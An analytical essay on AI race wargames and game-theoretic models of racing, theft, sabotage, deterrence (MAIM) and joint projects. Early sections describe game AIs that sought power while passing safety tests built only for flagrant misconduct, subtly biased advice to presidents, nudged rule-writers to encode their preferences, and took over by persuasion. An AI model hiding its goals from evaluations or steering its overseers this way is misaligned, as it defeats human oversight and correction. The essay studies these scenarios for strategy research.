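The AI in the "Optimal China" game wanted power but accepted some ethical limits. The US labs' safety tests mostly checked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI wouldn't have engaged in, so they didn't detect its desire for power.

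Game theorists call a player's hidden characteristics, such as the AI's goals, its type. The AI Futures exercise draws these goals at random from a set that includes good, bad and mixed ones. Suppose 40% of the possible AIs are dangerous, and a safety test catches half of the dangerous ones without ever failing a safe one. Out of 100 AIs, 60 safe and 20 dangerous ones pass, so an AI that passes still has a 25% chance of being dangerous. If the dangerous AIs never show the behavior the test is meant to detect, all 40 pass and the chance remains 40%, although the lab's staff may feel reassured.

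An AI player can also influence events without controlling any weapons or chips. The participant who described the two AI Futures games concluded that, once AI passes a certain level of capability, everyone of strategic importance has to rely on AI advisers. The AIs in the game used any conflict between humans to advance their own goals.

A small bias in this advice could have a large effect. Suppose a pause survives only if both presidents hold back, and each independently has a 50% chance of doing so. The pause then survives 25% of the time. If AI advisers make each president 20 percentage points less likely to hold back, it survives only 9% of the time. The presidents might not notice the bias, because each was already undecided.

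The advice an AI gives can even lead to changes in its own goals. A company's AI may begin by following the company's written rules for its behavior and letting people correct it. But if the people who revise those rules come to trust its judgment, they may gradually write its preferences into the rules.

Human conflict also affected the AIs. During a power struggle at a US lab in the "Optimal China" game, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AIs' standing instructions. Copies of the same AI with different instructions often came into conflict, so an AI was not always a single player.

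### Millions of AIs or a few large groups

One reader of the participant's account thought the game had too few AIs. The reader expected thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, because identical copies of an AI can pursue different goals if their users instruct them differently.

Someone involved in the game replied that computing power is very unevenly distributed. OpenAI's data centers ran about 20% of all the AIs in the game at first, and slightly more than half at one point. These AIs had essentially the same instructions and goals. The five largest groups controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. On this view, a game needs one to four main AI factions, and the many small AIs can cause trouble and issue warnings but have little power.

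The coalition example suggests an exception. If influence depended only on computing power, a group with more than half of it would need no partners. But if two rival groups had 45% each and small AIs had the remaining 10%, any two of the three could outweigh the third. The small AIs would then matter as much as either large group, provided they acted together. Acting together would be difficult for AIs that work for millions of different users.

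The public's access to AI also varied during the game. In one phase, a company kept the most advanced model to itself, and a single AI with nearly half the world's computing power was far ahead of all the others. In another phase, ordinary people could use the most advanced models. Their AIs didn't affect the outcome much, though the participant thought they could have if a pause had given them time to catch up with the ones inside the labs.

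### Can a person play a superintelligence?

As Adler acknowledged, a real superintelligence could probably think of better plans than his.

He also had very little time. A half-hour round can represent three months, or about 2,200 hours. One copy of an AI could work through all of them without a break, and a company might run thousands of copies. The person who plays the president has the same half hour, but the format handicaps the AI more because a real president couldn't work around the clock or make copies.

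An exercise can also make the AI too powerful. A human player can't be superhumanly persuasive, so at some point the group has to assume that the AI's arguments work. The participant in the "Optimal China" game wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises. If the facilitator is too generous, a mediocre plan can succeed because the group assumes its target is convinced. A person playing the AI may therefore come up with too few strategies and still win too often.

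The objection matters less in the early rounds. According to the participant, an AI can effectively take over by persuading people when it is very good at this but not yet superhuman. A talented human negotiator is a fairly good stand-in for an AI at that level. By the final rounds, the AI is supposed to be far more capable than anyone at the table, and its moves depend mostly on what the player and the facilitator imagine it could do.

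## Leaks, theft and attacks on a rival's program

A player who can't get an agreement with a leading rival, or find allies to press for one, can still act directly against the rival's program. A leak or a spy reveals how far ahead the rival is, and theft lets the player copy its work. Sabotage or a chip shortage slows the program down, and an attack can destroy it.

Most race models hold fixed what leaks, theft and attacks change. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team's capability comes from a random draw, and the modeler decides what everyone knows. Changing those settings by hand gives a rough idea of what the moves would do. One example is the earlier race between teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, in which each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and the highest score (capability minus safety level) wins.

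| What happens before the teams choose their safety levels | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and each team knows only its own capability | 0.45 | 55% |
| The weaker team secretly learns the stronger team's capability | 0.15 | 85% |
| A leak tells both teams everything | 0.30 | 70% |
| The weaker team steals enough to reach 0.8, and both know it | 0.10 | 90% |
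| Sabotage cuts the stronger team to 0.7, and both know it | 0.10 | 90% |
| An attack removes the stronger team | 1 | 0% |

Secret spying is worse in this case than a leak to everyone. The stronger team doesn't know about the spy, so it chooses a safety level of 0.45 and scores 0.45. The weaker team can narrowly beat that score by cutting its own safety to slightly under 0.15, and it will, because it prefers even a 15% chance of success to letting the rival win.

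A leak can also make the race safer. If the weaker team's capability were only 0.3, the stronger team would learn from the leak that it led by 0.6 and would raise its safety from 0.45 to 0.6. In a two-team race like this one, revealing everything increases safety whenever the weaker team has less than half the stronger team's capability.

The result in the last row is too optimistic. The surviving team takes every precaution because it has no rival left, but the model leaves out war and doesn't let the team that lost its program rebuild it or retaliate.

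### Leaks and open publication

In a deliberate leak, someone with legitimate access to a secret passes it to someone who isn't supposed to have it. In a theft, someone takes the secret without the owner's permission, and in open publication the owner releases it. Everyone can see a publication or a leak reported in a newspaper, but the victim of a theft may still believe its lead is intact.

A leak can reveal a developer's lead, and it can also give others the model behind it. In February 2023 Meta offered approved researchers the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of its LLaMA model. Within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

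Published accounts of exercises contain very little about leaks. One leak appears in the sample ending that Avin and colleagues printed from their game with three presidents, where several sources confirmed to the *New York Times* that AGI existed. Avin and colleagues don't give the sources' motive or attribute the leak to a player, so the facilitator may have added it to the story. The sources disagreed so widely about whether the system was safe that the report would have worried a president without making clear how to respond. No result was recorded, because the game was over and no president had another turn.

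A leaker's motive probably determines who receives the leak. An employee who thinks a system is unsafe might go to a regulator with the power to stop it, or to the press if the regulator does nothing. One who fears that a single company will dominate the world might leak to a rival, which has much the same effect as theft.

A leak requires a player who knows the secret and has a reason to reveal it. In the 2019 version of Intelligence Rising, a company team consisted of a chief executive and the head of the AI lab, so a leaker would have had to betray a teammate. The AI Futures exercise assigns a company's leadership and its safety team to different players, who may want different things. Leaks should be more common there, but the accounts of those games are too sparse to check this.

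Avin and colleagues wanted to use the 2019 game to learn what makes a team publish its results instead of keeping a project secret, and how other teams respond when they suspect secret research. In their early findings, they list secret research and espionage among the topics that came up, but they don't answer either question.

A team that is behind has one fairly clear reason to publish a model for free when it is almost as good as the leader's. Customers would have less reason to pay the leader, who would then have less money for research. The leader might publish for other reasons, such as attracting researchers or reassuring a nervous government.

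An AI lab that suddenly stops publishing could also reveal that it has a secret, so a team with a breakthrough to hide may need to keep publishing something. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

### Theft

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising say that theft of AI models or secrets is among the most common events in their games. Thefts late in a game have overturned leads that had looked secure.

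A late theft gets more for the same effort. If each turn covers two years of game time, a thief who copies the leader's best model after the first turn gains two years of progress up the technology tree, and one who waits until after the fourth gains eight. The victim of the later theft also has little time left to respond.

Stolen model weights give the thief a working system immediately, while stolen research methods take longer to become useful but help the thief build the next system. Teams can also get both without stealing. Avin and colleagues list espionage, acquisitions and collaborations as ways their participants obtained information, and participants also tried to tempt researchers to change company or country.

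Poaching researchers closes a gap faster than copying a model does, because the leader loses the researchers its rival gains but still has its model after it is copied. If one lab has 50 top researchers and another has 40, they are equal after only five researchers move from the first to the second.

Theft can also put a powerful system in the hands of people who know little about its flaws. In Intelligence Rising, a thief who deploys a stolen system adds another safety roll that could end in disaster. The extra roll is probably too harsh for an exact copy, since a copy of a safe system should also be safe, at least until the thief retrains it or uses it very differently.

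The prospect of theft could slow a race. Suppose a breakthrough costs a lab 8 and is worth 10 if the lab keeps it secret, but only 4 if a rival copies it. With a 50% chance of theft, the breakthrough is worth 7 on average, so the lab won't fund it. Better security would make the research worthwhile again and speed up the race.

Game players may steal more readily than real governments would, because a failed theft loses them little more than a turn. But real labs may be easy targets. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe security at most of them as remarkably lax and think a well-resourced state could access their information. If they are right, frequent theft is one of the more realistic features of Intelligence Rising.

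### Chips and Taiwan

In about a third of the most recent Intelligence Rising games, competition for computing power drove China to act against Taiwan.

China could narrow the American lead by halting chip production in Taiwan, without gaining any extra chips itself. Suppose US companies have 60 units of computing power and add 20 a year with chips from Taiwan, while China has 20 and adds 5 a year with chips made at home. After two years the US would have 100 and China 30. If Taiwan's factories stopped at the start, the US would have only 60, and its lead would be 30 instead of 70.

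The US can keep training models with the 60 units it already has. This fits the facilitators' finding that disrupting the chip supply slowed AI progress but didn't stop it. They also found that such disruptions made the world less stable.

China could halt production at Taiwan's chip factories more easily than it could run them. The factories depend on machines, software and materials from the Netherlands, Japan and the US, which could refuse to supply a factory that China had seized. For a player representing China, attacking Taiwan is therefore mainly a way to slow the US down.

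A third of recent games is a lot, but that share doesn't predict what Beijing will do. China's leaders claimed Taiwan long before anyone made advanced chips there, and they would have to weigh the consequences of a real war, which a player experiences only as a change in a few scores. The game's separate rules for computing power also draw players' attention to chips.

One attack can also create a reason for another. In the "Optimal China" game of the AI Futures exercise, missile strikes on data centers made new chips far more important, which raised the value of controlling Taiwan or shutting it down. The participant who described the game pointed out that this could also happen without missiles if a new, much more efficient kind of AI needed a new kind of chip, because the old stock would then lose most of its value.

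One reader of that account thought China would quite probably take Taiwan and that people make too little allowance for it. The reader made an exception for a future in which AI improves itself extremely abruptly, because the race could then be over before a shortage of new chips made much difference.

### Attacks on the front-runner

In quite a few Intelligence Rising games, the team in second place attacked the leader. Axios reported in March 2025 that when governments in the game think they are falling behind, they sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers had become more concerned about this over the years.

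The attacker is usually the runner-up, which makes sense because a third-place team that destroyed the leader's program would face the consequences of the attack while another team took first place. The runner-up also tends to be strong enough to try.

The facilitators, who have run 43 games, found that military conflict never improved how a game ended. This contradicts the last row of the table above, where removing the stronger team removes the danger. In the "Optimal China" game, too, the AIs won easily despite the strikes on data centers.

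But players mostly go to war when a game is already going badly, so some of the games with wars would have ended in disaster anyway. Facilitators also decide the effects of a war, and those who think war is catastrophic will tend to rule that it is. The finding covers only attacks that took place, so it can't show whether the threat of an attack ever persuaded a leader to slow down.

RAND's exercises give some evidence of how officials think about such moves. In Two Moonshots, some participants recommended countering China's AI progress. Predd and colleagues report that participants' views about the advantage of reaching AGI first affected how seriously they considered options that could destabilize relations with China. Whether a government takes that risk may therefore depend heavily on a belief about the technology that nobody can yet verify.

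RAND ran Cyber Surprise, another Day After AGI scenario, six times, and Girven said in October 2025 that a coming report would cover it. RAND writes the crises in this series in advance, so Cyber Surprise can show more about how American officials react to a shock than about when a rival would choose to attack.

Most of the evidence that could fill these gaps is not public. RAND has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise account for 16 documented runs.

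### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that countries could avoid a race to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's attempts. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

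The argument starts from the claim that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. Its rivals couldn't rely on its promise to behave well. The most likely route to such power is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research without human involvement and quickly build much better AIs. A recursion could also escape everyone's control, so even the country's allies would have reason to fear it.

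Rivals would therefore want to stop the project, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they could, because the largest data centers are hard to hide or protect and the chip supply is fragile. Rivals would begin with mild measures such as covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks if those failed, and use physical attacks only as a last resort. A country that expects sabotage has less reason to start a recursion.

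*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that countries might drift into such a standoff by default. It is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it. Detection is harder than under mutual assured destruction, because a country can hardly miss a nuclear attack on itself, while recursive self-improvement might look from outside like the work of any other busy data center.

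AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to observe a rival's progress than MAIM's proponents admit. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 suspicious projects are attempting a recursion, and that spies correctly flag 8 of those but also wrongly flag 18 of the other 90. A country that attacked every flagged project would make 26 attacks, 18 of them mistaken.

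Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn of premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race itself, since frightened countries would spy on and sabotage each other even if no one had proposed MAIM. They want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, agree on ways to inspect each other's projects, and start with limited measures. On this view, MAIM is both a prediction of sabotage and a plan for making it less chaotic.

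The exercises support the prediction that rivals will sabotage a leading AI program more than they support the plan to restrain leaders with that threat. In Intelligence Rising, runners-up attacked leaders although no one had suggested a doctrine of sabotage to them. The leaders kept going, and no team delayed deployment for an imminent safety concern. A leader that ignores the chance that its own AI will cause a disaster might also ignore a rival's threat.

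This is weaker evidence against MAIM than it may seem, because the games didn't test the whole proposal. A leader can't respond to a threat that its rival never made, and inspections were rare. If a threat did work, the facilitators would have seen a leader slow down and no attack, which is easy to mistake for ordinary caution. Still, war never improved an ending, which gives some idea of the consequences if the threat fails.

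Another objection, from Rehman and colleagues, is that a threatened country loses roughly as much by giving up its project as it would if a rival destroyed it, so it might as well try to finish. If success is worth 50, the attempt costs 3 and the chance of escaping sabotage is 20%, trying gains the country 7 on average.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a country determined to race. That country would have to spend money protecting its project, and it might choose a slower and less dangerous method than a recursion. If it rejected every demand for inspections, its rivals would learn more about its intentions. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it doesn't show that the threat would prevent one, because the country would need to fear losing more than its AI project.

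David Abecassis argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, rivals would have to act against some earlier activity, which would probably look less threatening and be harder to justify attacking.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could get far enough ahead to dominate, since the US and China seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursive self-improvement in AI could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence, and he and Delaney argue that countries might not be able to tell who had sabotaged them or retaliate reliably. Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat works without either, because under MAIM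 a country disrupts a project before it becomes dangerous, as the US has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program.

The nuclear comparison also raises the problem that a country can respond to sabotage by hiding its work. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret program. A stable standoff requires monitoring, which would be harder if an AI project moved somewhere less visible after an attack.

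Protection against theft makes the problem worse, because a lab that keeps thieves away from its models also becomes harder to sabotage quietly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if the leading projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja say countries should avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. But if Beijing can still sabotage a lab, it may also be able to steal from it, and in the games theft kept the runner-up close to the leader.

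RAND's later race model is hardly encouraging either. In Root's simplest version, mutual sabotage never deters the countries from racing. Adding the option of a preemptive strike makes the competition less stable.

Some RAND researchers want to make attacks less rewarding rather than easier to threaten. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and assurances, along with greater resilience, instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the US to make its AI industry more resilient so that it can deter a conflict over AI without slowing its own progress. They draw on the Cold War, when each superpower protected enough of its nuclear forces to survive a first strike, so the other had little to gain by striking first.

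Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) implies the opposite lesson from the same period, because it depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. A well-protected data center gives a rival less reason to attack in a crisis, but also removes one of the few ways to stop a country that has decided to build superintelligence alone.

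## How one added move changes a race model

Most race models leave out both sabotage and joint projects, but a modeler can add either move to a small payoff table and see what changes. In this example, two countries each choose once, at the same time, whether to restrain their AI programs or race. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists the first country's payoff first.

| | Second country restrains | Second country races |
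|---|---|---|
| **First country restrains** | 3, 3 | −3, 4 |
| **First country races** | 4, −3 | 1, 1 |

Each country scores higher by racing, whether its rival races (1 instead of −3) or not (4 instead of 3), so both race and get 1 each, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### An inspected joint project

The added move lets each country put its AI work into a joint project, with inspectors who look for secret racing. If one country joins and the other joins or restrains, both get 3. If the other races, the inspectors notice early and the country that joined goes back to its own program. Both countries are then racing, but the one that joined has lost some time, so it gets 0.8 and the racer gets 1.

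| | Second restrains | Second races | Second joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First restrains** | 3, 3 | −3, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **First races** | 4, −3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.8 |
| **First joins** | 3, 3 | 0.8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Racing is no longer the best choice in every case. A country gets a payoff of 3 by joining a country that has already joined and 1 by racing against it, so joint work is an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a country that joins alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0.8.

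The project's payoff is no higher than that of mutual restraint. It is stable because a player who races alone now gets 1 instead of 4. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to real agreements, arguing that verification makes cheating less attractive if it keeps a cheater from building a large lead.

But suppose inspectors miss secret racing with probability m, and a cheater gets the original 4 if missed and 1 if caught. The expected payoff from cheating is then 4m + (1 − m) = 1 + 3m. Honest work yields 3, so the project is stable only if m is at most two thirds, which means inspectors need to catch only one cheater in three.

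That assumes each country is already sure that the other has joined. A country that joins while its rival races undetected gets the original −3. Joining beats racing only if a country is confident enough that its rival will join too, and the last column below shows how confident it must be.

| Chance that inspectors miss racing | A cheater expects | The cheater's partner expects | Confidence needed to join |
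|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 9% |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 25% |
| One third | 2 | −0.47 | 59% |
| 50% | 2.5 | −1.1 | 81% |
| Two thirds | 3 | −1.73 | 100% |

Weak inspections can therefore sustain a project between countries that already trust each other, but suspicious countries need much better ones to start it.

### A strike against a lone racer

In the first table, without the joint project, we can add a move that lets a restrained country strike a rival that is racing alone. A strike gives the striker −1 and the racer −2.

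| | Second restrains | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| **First restrains, and strikes a lone racer** | 3, 3 | −1, −2 |
| **First races** | −2, −1 | 1, 1 |

The threat is credible, meaning that the country would want to carry it out if its rival raced alone. Striking leaves the country with −1, while doing nothing leaves it with −3. A rival that foresees this expects −2 from racing alone and 3 from restraint, so it chooses restraint.

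Mutual racing is an equilibrium here as well. If both countries are racing and one stops, its best option is to strike the other, and its payoff still falls from 1 to −1. A country needs to be about 29% confident that its rival will hold back before holding back is worth the risk, compared with 9% for a joint project with perfect inspectors.

If fighting would leave the striker with −4 instead of −1, the threat fails. The country would rather accept −3 than fight, its rival knows this, and both face the original dilemma again. They could still announce that they would strike. If each believed the other, neither would race, and this would be a Nash equilibrium because nobody would have to act on the threat. Game theorists usually rule out such equilibria by requiring that a player would choose to carry out each threat, a condition called subgame perfection.

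The threat's credibility depends on how much fighting would hurt the striker, no matter how much it would hurt the racer. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing incentives states already have to threaten each other's AI projects, not advocating attacks. In this table, states have that incentive only if they would be better off fighting than losing the race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which nobody can hit back. A country that waits doesn't make a disaster any less likely, so the cost of the disaster drops out of its decision, however large it is. In a nuclear standoff that cost matters a great deal. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is at least

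(I + (1 − π)D)/π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from nuclear war, and I is a cost that the attacker pays either way. If π is 0.5 and I is 1, raising D from 10 to 20 raises the necessary prize from 12 to 22. Adding a strike to the race table restores some of this fear of retaliation.

### What false alarms do to the threat

The restrained country also has to detect the racing. If it does so with probability d and then strikes, a lone racer's expected payoff is 4 − 6d. That is less than 3 whenever d is above one sixth, so even poor surveillance could deter a racer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that projects open to this kind of surveillance would still have to keep their models away from non-state actors.

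False alarms do more damage than missed racing. Suppose an alarm sounds, and the country thinks there is a probability b that its rival is racing. If it strikes, it gets −1 whether or not the alarm is true. If it waits, it gets −3 when the alarm is true and 3 when it is false, or 3 − 6b on average. It should strike only if b is above two thirds. In the earlier example of flagged AI projects, b was 8 in 26, or 31%, so a country with these payoffs should wait.

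If the threat works and both countries always show restraint, every alarm is false. A country that understands this will ignore alarms, so its rival can race safely. With even rare false alarms, reliable mutual restraint is therefore no longer an equilibrium when the countries play only once.

An alarm is worth acting on only if the rival sometimes races. Suppose surveillance detects 90% of racing and raises a false alarm about 10% of restrained rivals. The rival would have to race about 18% of the time for b to equal two thirds. A country could avoid this problem by binding itself to strike after any alarm, but it would then sometimes attack a rival that had kept its word.

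### Moves that a player has not thought of

The tables so far assume that both countries know every move on the list. Standard game theory can handle players who are unsure of each other's payoffs or information, but it assumes they have thought of all the possible moves. The economist G. L. S. Shackle complained in 1972 that this assumption removes surprise from the theory (recalled in Schipper 2021, *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*). Researchers have since developed games with unawareness, which drop the assumption.

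*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) starts with a small example. Player A can stop, which gives both players 1, or continue. If A continues, B chooses between an outcome worth 0 to A and 2 to B, and one worth 2 to A and 3 to B. A should continue, because B will choose the second outcome. But if A has never thought of B's second option, A stops, and both end up worse off.

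A might also know about the option but doubt that B does. If B is unaware of it with probability p, continuing is worth 2(1 − p) to A, so A continues only if p is below one half. Similarly, a government might not open talks because it thinks its rival would never come up with a joint project.

Halpern and Rêgo represent such situations by writing a separate game for each view a player might have. In their generalized Nash equilibrium, each player does as well as possible in the game it thinks it is playing. A player that discovers a new move switches to a different game and to a plan it couldn't have prepared in advance.

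The threat of a strike can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. A country that has never thought of sabotage expects 4 from racing alone, so it races and gets −2.

Players may also suspect that they have missed something. Halpern and Rêgo model this suspicion with a "virtual move", which stands for anything the opponent might do that the player can't name. The player guesses the payoff. If a country guesses that its rival's unknown response to racing would leave it with −2, it should hold back if it thinks the chance of such a response is above one sixth. Halpern and Rêgo note that in war, suspecting an unknown enemy technology might encourage a side to seek peace.

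Deleting the moves a player doesn't know about gives the wrong answer. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2009) shows why with an example. Two people want to go to a concert together, but the first prefers Bach and the second prefers Stravinsky. The second would like a Mozart concert in a distant town even more, but can get there only in the first person's car. Lending the car would give the first person a payoff of 2. If the first person keeps it, the second can infer that the first must expect the payoff of 3 that comes from Bach, so the second should go to Bach too.

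Now suppose the Mozart concert is in town, but the second person has never heard of it and the first doesn't mention it. The second person doesn't know an offer was possible, so they can't infer anything from its absence and might go to either concert. Similarly, a country in a race that turns down a well-known proposal for a joint project reveals something about what it expects to gain by other means. But its rival can't learn this from the country's silence if the rival has never thought of a joint project.

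A player can do worse by misjudging what the other side knows, even when both sides know every move. In an example from Feinberg's *Games with Unawareness* (2021), Alice has a secret move that Bob has found out about, but she doesn't realize that he knows. If both understood the situation, each would get a payoff of 2. Alice uses her secret move, expecting to catch Bob off guard and get 4, but Bob is ready for it, so she gets 0 and he gets 1. A government could make the same mistake if it didn't realize that a rival had discovered its secret AI project.

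Ignorance can also help the players. In Feinberg's example, two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma ten times. In each round, both get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Both players know they can defect, but each thinks the other hasn't thought of it and would learn about it from seeing it done. Each therefore cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, expecting a total of 21. Each is surprised when the other also defects, and both end up with 18. With full mutual knowledge, the standard prediction is that they defect in every round and get nothing. Publicizing a new way to cheat on an AI agreement could therefore do harm even if every government had already thought of it privately.

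Discovery also makes it hard to define an equilibrium. In Schipper's simplest case, an employer delegates a task to an agent who has an option the employer hasn't thought of. The agent takes it and gets 10, and the employer gets 0. Next time the employer does the work alone. The first round was rational for both, but it can't be a settled pattern, because playing it changed the employer's understanding of the game. Schipper calls such games "self-destroying" and shows that rational play can always reach a game in which nobody discovers anything more. But two countries may race to superintelligence only once, in which case a country that learned of a move when its rival used it would have no second round in which to apply what it learned.

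### Adding strategies one at a time

If a modeler can describe all the strategies but there are too many to analyze together, a computer can add them gradually. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced a method called double oracle for this purpose. Their robot had to cross a room while an opponent placed sensors to spot it. The method has four steps:

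1. Start with one strategy for each side.
2. Find an equilibrium of this small game.
3. For each side, search the full list for the best response to the other side's equilibrium strategy, and add it to the small game.
4. Repeat until neither search turns up anything new.

In one of their tests, this took 18 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took nearly two and a half hours. The method is faster because it ignores strategies that are never a good response, such as paths that take the robot far out of its way. If the list of strategies is finite, the method always finishes, but *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) shows that the number of rounds can grow exponentially. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) applies the method to the board game Diplomacy and notes that a small subset of the possible actions is enough in many practical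 problems.

Double oracle can miss the kind of move that matters in a race. On the table with the joint project, the computer starts with restraint for both countries. It adds racing, the best response to restraint, and the equilibrium of this two-move game is mutual racing. The computer then searches the full list for the best response to a racer. That is still racing, since joining yields only 0.8, so the computer stops without adding the joint project. It doesn't add the strike either, because restraining and striking yields −1 against a racer. If joining had yielded 1.1 against a racer, the computer would have added it.

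McMahan and colleagues designed the method for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of such a game, so it doesn't matter which one the computer finds, but in a race it matters a lot. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald write in their 2024 survey, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, that the method also works in other games, but that analysts then generally care which equilibria they find.

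Researchers have run into this problem in the stag hunt, where hunters do best by catching a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. The choice between a joint project and racing has a similar structure. *A-PSRO* (2023) reports that in experiments with an extended stag hunt, other algorithms often got stuck in worse equilibria, while its own consistently found the best one. *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Gu and Wellman, 2025) describes a method that steers the search toward behavior that has produced high total payoffs. The method tended to find better equilibria in a bargaining game and a social dilemma.

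Adding moves can make a model's predictions worse for a while. Wellman and colleagues give an example with four strategies. They measure the error of each partial model by how much a player could gain by switching from its predicted strategy to any of the four. If a modeler adds the strategies in numerical order, the error rises from 3 to 4 to 5, then falls to zero when the fourth is added. Someone who adds two of three missing moves to a race model may therefore make its predictions worse. Double oracle does well in this example because it adds the fourth strategy immediately after the first.

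The computer still searches only the strategies its simulator allows. If nobody has programmed a way for two AI labs to merge, no search will find a merger.

### When a small model is good enough

Modelers have a good reason to leave most moves out. Wellman and colleagues point out that simplified models that isolate the important features of a situation have produced deep insights into markets, conflicts and organizations. The first table shows how two countries that each choose sensibly end up with a result that both dislike, which would be much harder to see in a table with fifty moves.

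In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries that either pause or race toward superintelligence, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four quantities determine the payoffs: the gap between the countries' capabilities, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues defend the model by calling these the minimal set for analyzing a moratorium.

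Depending on the quantities, both countries pause, both race, or they face a trust problem in which either outcome is stable. In another case, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it. They trace the trust problem and Subversion to two changes from the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. They replaced the range of safety levels with a choice between two, and they let a catastrophe be worse than losing the race. Even shortening the list of moves may have changed the results, but it is hard to tell how much each change contributed because they were made together.

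Their model leaves out sabotage, which could change the outcome in the Subversion case. A leader that had paused might well sabotage a rival about to overtake it, and a rival that expected this might pause too. The model can still show why a country that is behind is tempted to race, but a government shouldn't use it to predict that the country will race.

In general, a modeler can't defend leaving out a move if a real player could make it and it would change the answer to the question being asked. The first table supports the claim that once both countries are racing, neither gains by stopping alone, and this remains true after adding either the joint project or the strike. The table also seems to support the claim that countries will race whatever their rivals do, but either addition refutes it. A modeler can therefore use the simple dilemma to explain why a race persists, but not to argue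 that one is inevitable.

Even the claim about stopping alone depends on the model's payoffs. If the payoff for joining the project against a racer were 1.1 instead of 0.8, a country could gain by leaving a race unilaterally, and mutual racing would no longer be an equilibrium. Nobody has measured these payoffs for real governments.

Wellman and colleagues also warn that simplification may systematically exclude certain kinds of features. Race models seem to leave out moves that change who the players are or what they can promise, such as mergers and enforceable treaties, probably because these are hard to express as a payoff. If several models predict a race but all omit the same moves, their agreement adds little to what any one of them shows.

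## How much of the strategy space the exercises reveal

A modeler can add a missing move to a race model only after thinking of it. The economist Thomas Schelling described this limit in "The Role of War Games and Exercises", a chapter in the 1987 book *Managing Nuclear Operations*, where he wrote that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, can't "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) quotes the passage.

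An analyst working alone can't think of an idea that would never occur to them. Schelling called this an impossibility theorem and used it to explain what is special about games. Games also hold people's attention and let officials try out policies without having to defend them, but Schelling saw no reason in principle why ordinary analysis couldn't match the insights that come from those advantages. An opponent might think of what the analyst would not, and has a good reason to look for moves the analyst has overlooked. Avin and colleagues likewise think it is hard to come up with surprising scenarios without an adversary.

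The theorem also applies to groups. Ten people can't list what would never occur to any of them, so repeating an exercise with the same kind of people should turn up fewer and fewer new strategies.

### Nine million combinations a turn

Avin and colleagues list eleven types of action that players tried in their free-form games, from lobbying governments to interfering with a rival's computer systems. Intelligence Rising gives each team two policy actions a turn. If those were two different types from the list, each team would have 55 possible pairs, and the game's four teams together would have 55^4, or about 9.2 million, combinations per turn.

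There are far more strategies than that, because a strategy must include a reply to everything that could happen. In a game of only two turns, a strategy would consist of an opening pair and a reply to each of the 166,375 combinations the other three teams might have chosen. The number of such strategies has about 290,000 digits.

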